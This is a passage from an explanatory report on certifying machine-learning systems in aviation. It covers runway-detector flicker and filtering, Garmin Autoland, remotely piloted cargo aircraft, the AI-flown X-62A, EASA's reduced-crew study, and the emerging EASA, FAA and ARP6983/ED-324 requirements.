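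Other work brings the proofs closer to what a landing system needs. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) aims to certify the pose calculated from the keypoints as well as the keypoints themselves, by converting the problem into a form that existing verifiers can handle. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) uses joint requirements for several keypoints, because small errors in each can add up to a large error in the pose. *Robustness assessment of a runway object classifier* applies similar checks for noise, brightness and contrast to a network that Airbus is developing for taxiing.

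None of these proofs about perturbed images covers an entire landing. Santa Cruz and Shoukry write in *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) that a central obstacle to closed-loop verification is that it needs a mathematical model of how the image changes as the aircraft moves. For ACAS Xu that relation is simple geometry between two points, but for a camera it includes the runway's paint, the light, the weather and everything else in view. Panagiotis Kouvaros, interviewed about the Boeing work in SAIL's *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* (2023), likewise named larger networks and requirements for the whole system as the next problems.

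### A runway that comes and goes

The detector that Dario and colleagues tested reports a runway when its score exceeds 0.695. If the scores in three successive images are 0.71, 0.68 and 0.70, it reports a runway in the first and third but not the second, although the view has hardly changed. The monitors also have thresholds, so a passing cloud can switch the guidance off by moving an image's brightness across a limit.

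A tracker reduces this flicker by keeping a runway until the detector has missed it several times. Hysteresis also helps, for example by accepting a new runway at a score of 0.75 but dropping it only when its score falls below 0.6. A filter can then smooth the remaining errors in position.

The same filter can hide a failure. If it bridges a two-second gap in detections, an aircraft flying at 60 m/s travels 120 m without a new measurement while the outline on the cockpit display keeps moving smoothly. Glare or haze can lengthen these gaps. The system should record raw detections as well as filtered ones, and display the time since the last accepted image.

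Filtering can also turn an abrupt error into a gradual one. Suppose the detector switches to a parallel runway 200 m away, and the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new measurement. After three images, or half a second at Daedalean's rate, the estimate is 98 m from the first runway, about midway between the two. Each step is smaller than the original jump, so a monitor that checks only the filtered position may accept them all. The monitor has to compare the raw positions, and the system should withhold guidance until it has settled on one runway.

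## Automated co-pilots and the systems that avoid learned components

An aircraft can take off, fly to another airport and land without any learned component. An autopilot controls the aircraft, satellite navigation gives its position, and a database holds the location of every runway. Developers of automated co-pilots use this conventional equipment wherever they can. They use machine learning mainly for tasks that require a pilot to look out of the window or listen to the radio.

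Some co-pilot functions only give advice. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a decision aid whose maker says the pilot remains the decision-maker. Other systems take over when the pilot can't fly, share the work with a crew, or fly the whole trip while a remote pilot supervises. A pilot can reject bad advice, but when a system is in control, its bad commands move the aircraft immediately.

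| System | What the human does | Learned part, according to public descriptions | Civil approval in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin Autoland | Nothing, or watches | None mentioned | Certified since 2020 |
| Reliable Robotics' autonomy system | Supervises from the ground | None mentioned | In progress in the United States |
| Merlin Pilot | Flies alongside it | Understanding speech | In progress in New Zealand |
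| X-62A test aircraft | Sits in the cockpit as safety pilot | The flying itself | None, military tests only |

"None mentioned" is weaker than "none", because a company need not describe every part of its product in public.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland lands a light aircraft when its pilot can't. The FAA first certified it in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had it, according to Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. Once active, it works through a fixed sequence:

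1. Someone on board switches it on, or it switches itself on because the pilot has stopped responding or the cabin has lost pressure.
2. It selects an airport and a runway.
3. It tells air traffic control by radio what it is about to do.
4. It flies the approach, lands and stops.
5. It tells the passengers how to get out.

Airliners have landed automatically for decades, but their pilots choose the runway and set up the approach. Autoland uses rules to make those choices. The Bulgarian national broadcaster БНТ Новини reports in *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет* that the system takes into account each runway's distance and length.

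A simplified rule with invented numbers shows why this kind of program is easier to certify than a network. Suppose the program discards every runway shorter than 1,500 m and picks the nearest of the rest. Airport A is 20 km away with a 1,200 m runway, B is 45 km away with 2,000 m, and C is 46 km away with 2,700 m. The program picks B. If C were slightly closer than B, the program would pick C instead, but both runways are long enough and the program can keep its first choice. Engineers can also find the code that causes this switch, test the length rule with runways of 1,499 m and 1,500 m, and trace both tests to a written requirement.

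The first reported use of Garmin Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, when it lost cabin pressure. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* gives its altitude as 23,000 ft. Autoland activated automatically, radioed the tower a message that the aircraft would land in 19 minutes, and landed it safely.

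Early reports left it unclear whether the pilots were conscious. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported the FAA's statement that the pilot had lost contact with controllers. Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса* reported that the system's radio message mentioned crew incapacitation. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, then said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks, deliberately left Autoland engaged, and stood ready to take over. The FAA was still investigating when these reports appeared.

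If the operator is right, Autoland wrongly classified the pilots as incapacitated but landed the aircraft correctly. The error did little harm, since controllers would have cleared the runway in either case. But it shows that conventional software can also get a situation wrong when its sensors don't measure a relevant fact, in this case whether the pilots could still fly.

In October 2026, Daleo still counted only one real activation of Autoland (*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, 2026). One success is almost no evidence of reliability, so trust in Autoland has to rest on the tests and reviews done before certification.

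### Reliable Robotics

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is converting the Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, to fly with its pilot on the ground. The autopilot stays on from taxi to landing. To avoid traffic, the aircraft carries the FAA's ACAS X and a radar that Reliable Robotics built, according to the company. The standardised version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft uses tables, so the company needs no neural network to avoid traffic. The Caravan, which can weigh about four tonnes, can also much more easily carry a radar that would be too heavy for a delivery drone.

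Reliable Robotics first flew a Caravan with nobody aboard in 2023. The flight lasted about 12 minutes, including taxiing. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot* reports that the remote pilot was 50 miles away and that four FAA inspectors attended. In October 2026, a Caravan flew a demonstration at Albuquerque under a federal pilot programme. AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* reports that the FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was aboard or how long the flight lasted.

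Reliable Robotics is seeking a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an aircraft that already has a type certificate. The FAA agreed in 2022 which rules the system must meet. According to Reliable Robotics, by April 2026 the FAA had also accepted its plans and its methods for showing compliance, and the company was delivering the evidence. The chief executive has set a 2028 target for approval, which DroneXL (2026) expects to slip to early 2029. Accepting the plans means that the FAA agrees with the company on what to prove, but the FAA can still find the evidence inadequate.

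Joby, which bought Xwing's autonomy business, has a similar aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, reports that Joby's Caravan flew 3,199 miles without control inputs from the safety pilot. At 200 mph, that is about 16 hours of flight, which is only enough to show with 95% confidence that the pilot would have to step in less than about once every five hours.

### Merlin and the radio

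Merlin, a company in Boston, wants its system to work alongside human pilots before it replaces any. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority leads the certification in coordination with the FAA. Regulators review aircraft software in four stages: plans, development, verification and a final check. In August 2026, Merlin (2026) announced that its flight control computer and its automated communication system had passed the verification stage.

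Merlin's system has to understand air traffic controllers, and it uses machine learning to do so. The company says it has settled an issue paper, a document in which the regulator and the applicant agree how to handle something the rules don't cover well. This one sets out what evidence Merlin must supply for its learned language processing. Reviewing the code that runs the network doesn't provide that evidence.

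A small change in a spoken instruction can call for a very different manoeuvre. "Turn left" and "turn right" differ by one word, which a burst of static can hide. Pilots already read each instruction back so that the controller can correct mistakes. Suppose a flight receives 25 instructions, the speech-recognition network gets 1% of them wrong, and controllers catch nine errors in ten (all invented figures). An uncorrected error then occurs about once in 40 flights. The check works only if the aircraft reads back the instruction that its software is about to follow, rather than a separate transcript of the words. Conventional software can then reject any altitude below the terrain, though it can't detect a plausible but incorrect heading.

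A crew that hears the same radio call can catch more of these errors, so it makes sense to introduce the function with pilots aboard. Merlin (2026) describes a version for large cargo aircraft that handles systems and communications while the crew concentrates on decisions. The company is also adapting the system to the C-130J military transport, and this adaptation passed a preliminary design review in March 2026.

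### The X-62A, where the learned component flies

In a programme sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, software agents trained by machine learning have directly controlled the flight path of the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16. The agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022, after less than three years of development in simulators, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

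The aircraft made 21 test flights up to September 2023, when it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose passes. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the two aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. Officials said the agents performed well but kept the number of wins secret, so outsiders can't judge how well they fought.

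Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Some changes took less than a day, and the team sometimes loaded new software in flight, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). A civil developer would have to show what each change affected and repeat the relevant tests before flying passengers.

The Air Force could work this fast because its safety case did not depend on the agents. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit, and a "safety trip" system, a form of run-time assurance, limited what the agents could do. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits this system with letting the team update agents and fly them again within hours. The system had to act automatically in the closest passes, because no pilot can recognise and correct a mistake in 1.1 seconds.

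The programme has since moved from simulated target data to real sensors. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 interceptions in eight flights, in which an agent used an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards a live T-38 jet. The Air Force also tested stricter safety rules that keep agents within limits set by the user. It has modified more F-16s for such work, and *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that their tests had begun by July 2026.

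### Why the military approval does not carry over

A military test approval covers a particular aircraft, a list of manoeuvres and a stretch of controlled airspace. The pilot knows the risks and has an ejection seat. The service accepts the remaining risk itself and can stop the tests after any flight. A civil type certificate lets many operators fly aircraft of the same design for decades, over people who have not accepted the risk.

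The X-62A flights are also weak statistical evidence of safety. Even if every flight had used the same software, 21 flights without a serious failure would show only that serious failures occur on fewer than about one flight in seven. The software kept changing, so the flights are even weaker evidence about any one version. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Air Force's test pilot school, said there was no path yet to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

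Reliable's uncrewed system uses conventional automation. The military has judged it airworthy for its own use while the FAA's work continues, according to an abstract of an article by Bloomberg (2026). A developer can reuse military flight data and design documents in a civil application, but it still has to show that they cover civil conditions and the version of the software it wants to sell.

### The European study of smaller crews

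Aircraft manufacturers asked EASA to consider two ways of flying airliners with fewer pilots. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot flies during the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole way. EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, and the study's final reports came out in 2025.

The researchers first described how a normal two-pilot crew works, then asked what changes when one pilot is resting. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They used an A320 simulator to study sleepiness, fatigue and boredom, and an A350 simulator to study normal flying and equipment failures. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the results for the first concept.

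Sleep inertia slows a pilot's thinking for a while after waking. European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes in the cruise, after which that pilot should not take control for 20 minutes. The new concept would extend the rest to between 120 and 150 minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews performed after an early wake-up, but few pilots took part, and earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

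Most pilots in the failure tests found it hard to respect the recovery period. Many thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to wait while a colleague handled an emergency alone. Crews also reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest. The researchers had given them no procedure for briefing the returning pilot, so providing one might help.

The study also found that today's cockpits could not adequately make up for incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness or the loss of cross-checking between pilots, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). When only one pilot is awake, no one else is there to notice if that pilot enters a wrong altitude in the autopilot or falls asleep.

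Autoland must be far more reliable to replace an airliner's second pilot than to back up the only pilot of a light aircraft. If the light aircraft's pilot is incapacitated, a system that fails once in 100 emergencies still saves 99 of every 100 flights that would probably have crashed. If an airline pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours (an invented figure), an airliner with one pilot and the same system would crash once in 100 million hours, ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. With two pilots, both would have to be incapacitated at once, which is very rare unless they share a cause such as bad food or lost cabin pressure.

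The study concluded that nobody can currently show that a reduced crew is as safe as two pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) adds that EASA wants more research and new technology before going further. The study did not prove that reduced crews are dangerous. The researchers could not estimate how much the manufacturers' planned support systems would help, because the manufacturers had not given them details. The pilots' federation IFALPA makes the stronger claim that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without reducing safety. Its members' jobs depend on the outcome, but those who want to remove the pilot do bear the burden of proof.

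### A time budget for handing over

The same difficulty arises whenever a learned function disengages and a human has to take over. The person has to notice, work out what the aircraft is doing, choose a response and carry it out. Suppose camera-based landing guidance stops 560 m before the runway, where Daedalean's system reached the end of its range. At 60 m/s, the aircraft is 9.3 seconds from the threshold. The times below are illustrative, not measured.

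| Step | Pilot on board, watching the runway | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that guidance has stopped | 1 s | 3 s |
| Understand the situation | 3 s | 6 s |
| Decide to go around and give the command | 2 s | 2 s |
| Delay in the radio link | None | 1 s |
| Aircraft stops descending | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 8 s | 14 s |

On a 3-degree approach, the aircraft sinks about 25 m in 8 seconds. It started at about 29 m, so even the attentive pilot levels off only about 4 m above the ground, and the remote supervisor responds too late.

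Designers can avoid this handover by letting conventional software act first. If guidance stops, the autopilot starts a go-around at once, and the human has several minutes to decide what to do. This works as long as the aircraft has fuel, a working engine and a clear path to climb. It also requires a firm rule about when control returns to the learned function, because intermittent runway detection could otherwise switch control back and forth.

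Such a solution is harder to use for avoiding traffic. In the earlier head-on example, the drone had 1 second to choose and start a turn, and had to detect the other aircraft at about 2,200 m. If a remote pilot takes 12 seconds from noticing the aircraft to sending the command, the drone must detect it at about 3,500 m. Reliable Robotics has described its system both as resolving traffic conflicts autonomously and as giving alerts and guidance to a remote pilot who remains responsible, so it is unclear which reaction time applies. Both descriptions can be true if the autopilot flies the manoeuvre and the pilot is responsible for it, but only an automatic manoeuvre avoids the extra 11 seconds.

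When one supervisor is responsible for several aircraft, their learned functions can also disengage at the same time. If fog reaches an airport while five aircraft are approaching it, all five cameras may lose the runway in the same minute. A company that plans its staffing around the average number of requests for help will then have too few people. In an airliner whose second pilot is asleep, there is more time to take over, but the pilot also needs longer to do so. At 450 knots, the aircraft covers 150 nautical miles during a 20-minute recovery from sleep.

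### How much of this needs learning

Those who favour conventional automation can argue that a learned component adds a certification problem to tasks engineers have already solved. Autoland already lands aircraft in an emergency, and Reliable's published design covers taxi, take-off, cruise, landing and traffic without a declared learned component. Satellite navigation locates the aircraft, radar finds the traffic, and fixed rules choose the runway. Existing standards describe how to verify such software.

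The opposing argument is that conventional systems rely on conditions that don't always hold. Autoland depends on satellite navigation, an accurate runway database and controllers who keep the runway clear. A jammer can cut off the satellite signal, a database can't show a vehicle parked on the runway, and no list of rules covers everything a controller might say. People handle these cases by looking and listening, and on this view learned components are the best available substitute.

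The two sides are partly talking about different aircraft. For a Caravan that flies between a few known airports, with room for a radar and a pilot on the ground, the conventional design is stronger, and learned components would add little that the FAA could easily approve. But part of that strength comes from the remote pilot, who can talk to controllers and handle situations the rules don't cover. If an operator wants one person to supervise ten aircraft, the aircraft have to do most of that work themselves, and much of it is perception and speech.

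## The rules being written in Europe and the United States

Neither Europe nor the United States has finished its rules for learned components, so a developer who needs one has to agree with an authority on what evidence it will accept. EASA is writing general requirements first and will apply them to particular aircraft and operations later. The FAA is starting with individual projects and expects general standards to follow. An industry committee is also drafting a technical standard that both authorities might accept.

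### The European proposal and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as risk management, data, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules must take these requirements into account, though the requirements do not apply to aircraft directly. EASA is working on this in rulemaking task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which is a draft for public comment. The group that helped develop the draft included the FAA, Amazon, Boeing and Thales, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

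The proposal covers EASA's Levels 1 and 2, which are systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA (2026) set out the four main levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the subdivisions. The runway examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | What a runway detector might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Sort recorded approaches after the flight |
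| 1A | Assists a person | Outline the runway on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Recommend a go-around |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person | Steer the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person | Work out with the pilot which runway to use |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Land an uncrewed aircraft under a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Land with nobody able to step in |

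These levels are separate from the development assurance levels A to E, which depend on how bad a failure would be. A Level 1 display could still need a high assurance level if the pilot has no other way to find the runway.

EASA described the main requirements to Halldale. The applicant must define the operational domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it. The three data sets must be independent, and the applicant must be able to trace where the data came from. The applicant must then verify the system's performance and robustness, and set measurable indicators for detecting any decline in performance during service. The system may not learn during operation, but developers can retrain it on the ground and release the new version through a controlled change.

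Bezzecchi and colleagues distinguish the explanations that engineers and auditors need about a model from those that a pilot needs to use its output. A map of the pixels that influenced the network may help an engineer, but a pilot on final approach needs to know whether to trust the glide slope. The human-factors requirements cover training, alerts and the ability to take over. EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", as the 9-second handover in the previous section shows.

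EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept none at assurance levels A or B. A developer also may not lower a component's level merely because it is a small part of a larger system. This restriction matters for run-time assurance, where a trusted monitor is supposed to justify a lower level for the function it watches. A monitor is a better reason to lower the level than the component's size, but a developer would want EASA's agreement before designing an aircraft that relies on that argument.

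Pilots want stricter limits. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose decisions nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, the second demand would exclude almost any network that processes images, including one that only draws an outline on a display. The association has a stronger case against Level 2, where the system acts and the pilot has to notice its mistakes.

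### An unfinished link to the aircraft rules

The consultation was due to last three months, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal. EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026, but does not appear to have published it by early December.

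The second proposal connects the general requirements to the rules under which EASA approves aircraft. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, lists 17 sets of regulations to amend, including those on initial airworthiness, air operations and drones. Until EASA amends them, applicants for a type certificate have a description of good evidence, but no general rule requires them to provide it.

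For now, authorities use special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design feature that the existing rules did not anticipate. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* follows EASA's framework and states that the British specifications for light aeroplanes are not adequate for machine learning. A special condition lets a project go ahead, but the applicant has to negotiate the details.

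### Issue 03 and advanced automation

EASA tests ideas in concept papers before turning them into rules. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and is the basis for the rulemaking. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the coverage to Level 3, to reinforcement learning, and to symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules.

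Reinforcement learning needs different evidence because its training data contain no right answers. A tester can compare a runway detector's output with the labelled corners of the runway, but has only the reward for judging a network that learned to avoid traffic by trial and error. A collision may result from a turn the network made 30 seconds earlier, so the developer has to test whole encounters. Whether the data are representative also depends on the simulator, since a network can learn to exploit its errors.

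Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes expert systems and "search and optimisation methods" in symbolic AI. Read broadly, this category might cover the ACAS X tables, which engineers calculated by optimisation, or Garmin's rules for choosing a runway. Developers can already verify both by conventional means, so the final text needs to state clearly what the category covers to avoid adding work for no benefit.

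At Level 3B nobody can override the system, so a developer can no longer count on a pilot to catch its errors. For that part of the safety case, the developer needs either a monitor or better evidence about the network. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Levels 2 and 3A, and none until 2050 for Level 3B.

### The FAA's project-by-project approach

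The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, after two years of meetings with industry. The roadmap contains principles and plans but no detailed certification requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to use existing safety processes wherever they work, begin with functions whose failure does little harm, and gain experience on drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights. The FAA will start with "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before flight, rather than "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and build the system.

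The FAA settles the details in issue papers, like the one for Merlin's speech recognition. The avionics maker Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operational domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could show compliance.

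Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify new learned algorithms. The example supports only part of that conclusion. The FAA agreed to a method of showing compliance, which is a step before approving a product. DO-178C does not require structural coverage at level D, so the example avoided the hardest conflict between neural networks and the software guideline. The conventional algorithm could also supply a correct answer for any input, as the table does for the ACAS Xu networks. A runway detector at level C would need structural coverage and has no comparable source of correct answers.

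In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has also named six characteristics that a trained model's requirements should cover. The descriptions below are based on those of Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the examples are for a runway detector.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the answers in the modelling data | Corners within 2 pixels of their labels |
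| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its domain | Reports a runway by day, gives no guidance at night |
| Expected error | Size of the error when the model is in use | Average height error on new approaches |
| Level of confidence | How sure the developer can be of the result | 95% confidence, based on 300 approaches |
| Sensitivity | How much a change of input changes the output | Movement of a corner when the image gets brighter |
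| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Images for every permitted sun angle |

The FAA's definition of behaviour overlooks unintended behaviour inside the operational domain, because it counts output inside the domain as intended and output outside it as unintended. The maintenance flag in the first section was dangerous because it could unlock the thrust reverser under normal conditions. A network could likewise respond to an odd pattern of shadows on a clear day, well inside its domain. The developer should count that response as unintended and look for such responses inside the domain.

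American researchers have also called for rules written specifically for AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards, new certification processes and more research on real-time monitoring. These recommendations go further than the roadmap, which favors existing processes. Part 108, the proposed rule for drones, would also rely on industry standards.

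### The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324

DO-178C became the common software guideline because both the FAA and EASA accept it. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working on a similar document for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's members come from industry, universities and regulators.

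The draft treats the learned models and the data processing needed to run them as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". For a runway detector, this would include the software that crops and resizes the image. Grouping them is useful because even a perfect network gives a wrong position if it receives the wrong crop. The developer takes the constituent through a life cycle much like the W-shaped process: requirements (including the operational domain), data management, model design, verification and implementation. The existing software and hardware guidelines still apply to implementation.

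The number of objectives depends on the assurance level. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the first edition of the standard as covering only frozen models trained by supervised learning, at level C or below. A developer whose safety assessment calls for level A or B cannot use it. The edition also excludes human factors and information security, so a developer who follows the whole standard would still have to meet EASA's human-factors requirements.

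According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA thinks it focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA is right to ask for more evidence about the network itself, because a developer can follow a careful training process and still know little about what the network will do with a particular image. DO-178C also prescribes a process, but following it produces requirements, traces and tests for individual lines of code.

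The publication date has moved at least twice. EUROCAE once gave a target of 31 December 2025. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and by August the target was June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited more comments until mid-September. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The standard had probably not been published by early December.

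The committee's report on use cases, which will provide worked examples, was due in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it for June 2027, along with a report on reinforcement learning. The first developers to use the standard may therefore have to interpret it without the examples.

### Properties in place of prescribed steps

If nobody knows which steps are sufficient for a neural network, an authority could state what must be true of the finished system and let the applicant argue for it. Specialists from industry, NASA and the FAA developed this idea in the 2010s under the name Overarching Properties. The NASA researcher C. Michael Holloway explained the three properties in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). In simplified form, they are:

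- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The maintenance flag would violate innocuity, but its developer could remove it. A neural network has no separate branch to remove, so its developer has to argue that any unintended responses from the network as a whole are acceptable.

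This approach is attractive because an applicant can combine different kinds of evidence. Christensen and colleagues cite a literature review which found that formal verification, run-time monitoring and architectural limits each meet only some certification objectives. An argument for correctness could use proofs for small changes in brightness, flight tests for new runways, and a monitor for heights below a safe limit.

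Critics object that the Overarching Properties move the burden of proof without reducing it. Under DO-178C, the authority has accepted in advance that certain steps provide enough assurance, and the applicant shows that it took them. With the properties, the applicant also has to show that its evidence is enough, and two reviewers may disagree about whether it is. The critics are right that the properties would not reduce the amount of proof required, since a dangerous response in a network with 2 million weights would be just as hard to find. But the properties could prevent wasted effort, because an applicant would have no reason to measure statement coverage of a few multiplication loops and offer it as evidence about the network.

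### A runway detector under the European objectives

Suppose a company wants to add a camera-based landing aid to a light aircraft. A network finds the runway, conventional software calculates the glide slope, and a display shows the result. The pilot flies the approach by day and can see the runway, so this is a Level 1 system. The company's safety assessment classes misleading guidance as a major failure, which requires level C. This is the highest level that EASA would initially accept and the highest that the draft standard covers.

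The table gives the main European objectives (the codes come from EASA's concept paper) and the matching steps of the draft standard.

| Objective | Step in the draft standard | Evidence the company would offer | Where it is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the operational domain | Requirements | Limits on distance, angle, light, visibility and runway type | Conditions that nobody thought to list |
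| Data quality and completeness (DM-07, DM-08) | Data management | Checked labels and a count of images for each condition | Combinations of conditions |
| Training environment and performance measures (LM-02, LM-03, LM-05) | Model design | Error targets, training records, results on independent data | Records show how the network was made, not everything it does |
| Generalisation (LM-04) | Verification | Error limits from new approaches at new runways | Few independent approaches |
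| Complete verification (LM-16) and robustness | Verification | Tests with noise, glare and blur, and proofs for some images | Most of the domain lies between the tested images |
| No loss in conversion (LM-06) | Implementation | Comparison of the trained and installed networks | Scores close to a threshold |
| Explainability and human factors | Human factors are outside the first edition | Runway outline on the display, simulator trials with pilots | Rare errors that look plausible |
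| Monitoring in service | Outside the steps listed above | Comparison with satellite navigation | No comparison when satellite navigation fails |

The company has to write the first entry itself, because EASA requires the applicant to define the operational domain. It could copy the limits that Daedalean used, such as daylight and at least 4 km of visibility. It also has to decide whether to include wet runways, snow at the runway edges, worn paint and a dirty lens. It needs data for every condition it includes, and the pilot or the system must have a way to recognise the conditions it excludes.

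### Counting the boxes

To check that the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes, or hypercubes, and checking each one. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that applicants must show that the domain contains no safety gaps, which becomes difficult as the number of conditions grows. If the company lists 10 conditions and divides each into 5 ranges, there are 5¹⁰ boxes, or about 9.8 million. The 110,000 images of LARD 2.0 could fill only about 1% of them.

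The company could instead cover every pair of conditions. Ten conditions form 45 pairs of 25 boxes each, a manageable total of 1,125. But a network might handle low sun on a dry runway and a wet runway at noon, yet fail when low sun reflects off a wet runway with worn markings. Checking pairs would not reveal that this combination of three conditions was missing. The company would need a reason to believe that such combinations do not matter, or it would have to test the ones that pilots and engineers consider most likely to cause trouble.

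The tools that prepare the data need checking too. According to EASA, a developer may not need to qualify an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. One example of an AI tool is the network that corrected runway coordinates for LARD 2.0. If the company used a similar network, inspecting a sample of the labels would catch frequent errors but would not be full verification. The company would have to check every runway's coordinates, perhaps by survey, or qualify the network.

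### What the pilot can be expected to catch

Suppose the detector gives misleading guidance on one approach in 1,000, and the pilot misses one in 100 of these errors. An uncorrected error then occurs once in 100,000 approaches. To support the first two rates with 95% confidence, the company needs 3,000 approaches without a misleading result and 300 simulator trials in which the pilot always notices the error.

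The multiplication also assumes that the pilot is equally likely to notice an error in all conditions. If half of the errors occur in haze, where the pilot misses one in five, the overall share missed rises from 1% to 10.5%, and uncorrected errors occur about once in 9,500 approaches. The simulator trials should therefore use the conditions in which the network fails, which the company can identify only after testing the network.

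Pilots who follow the display for years may also become worse at judging the glide slope by eye, the skill that the safety case depends on. EASA's ethics objectives include the risk that people lose skills, according to Waller. A trial with pilots new to the system cannot measure that effect. The company could offer recurrent training without the display, but it would have no long-term data at the time of approval.

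### Moving the network to the aircraft

The evidence is strongest for the conversion to the flight computer, because the trained network provides a reference answer for every image. The company can run both versions on all its test data and measure the differences. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the company must do this after integration, since testing the software and hardware separately cannot show whether the installed model still behaves like the trained one.

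A small change in a score matters when the score is close to the threshold. Suppose the system reports a runway when its score exceeds 0.695, and the conversion can change a score by 0.002. An image that scored 0.696 before conversion might score 0.694 afterwards, and the runway would disappear from the display. The company can list every test image with a score between 0.693 and 0.697 and check what the system does when the result changes. A short gap in guidance may be acceptable at 3 km but not at 600 m.

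### Stability and permitted jumps

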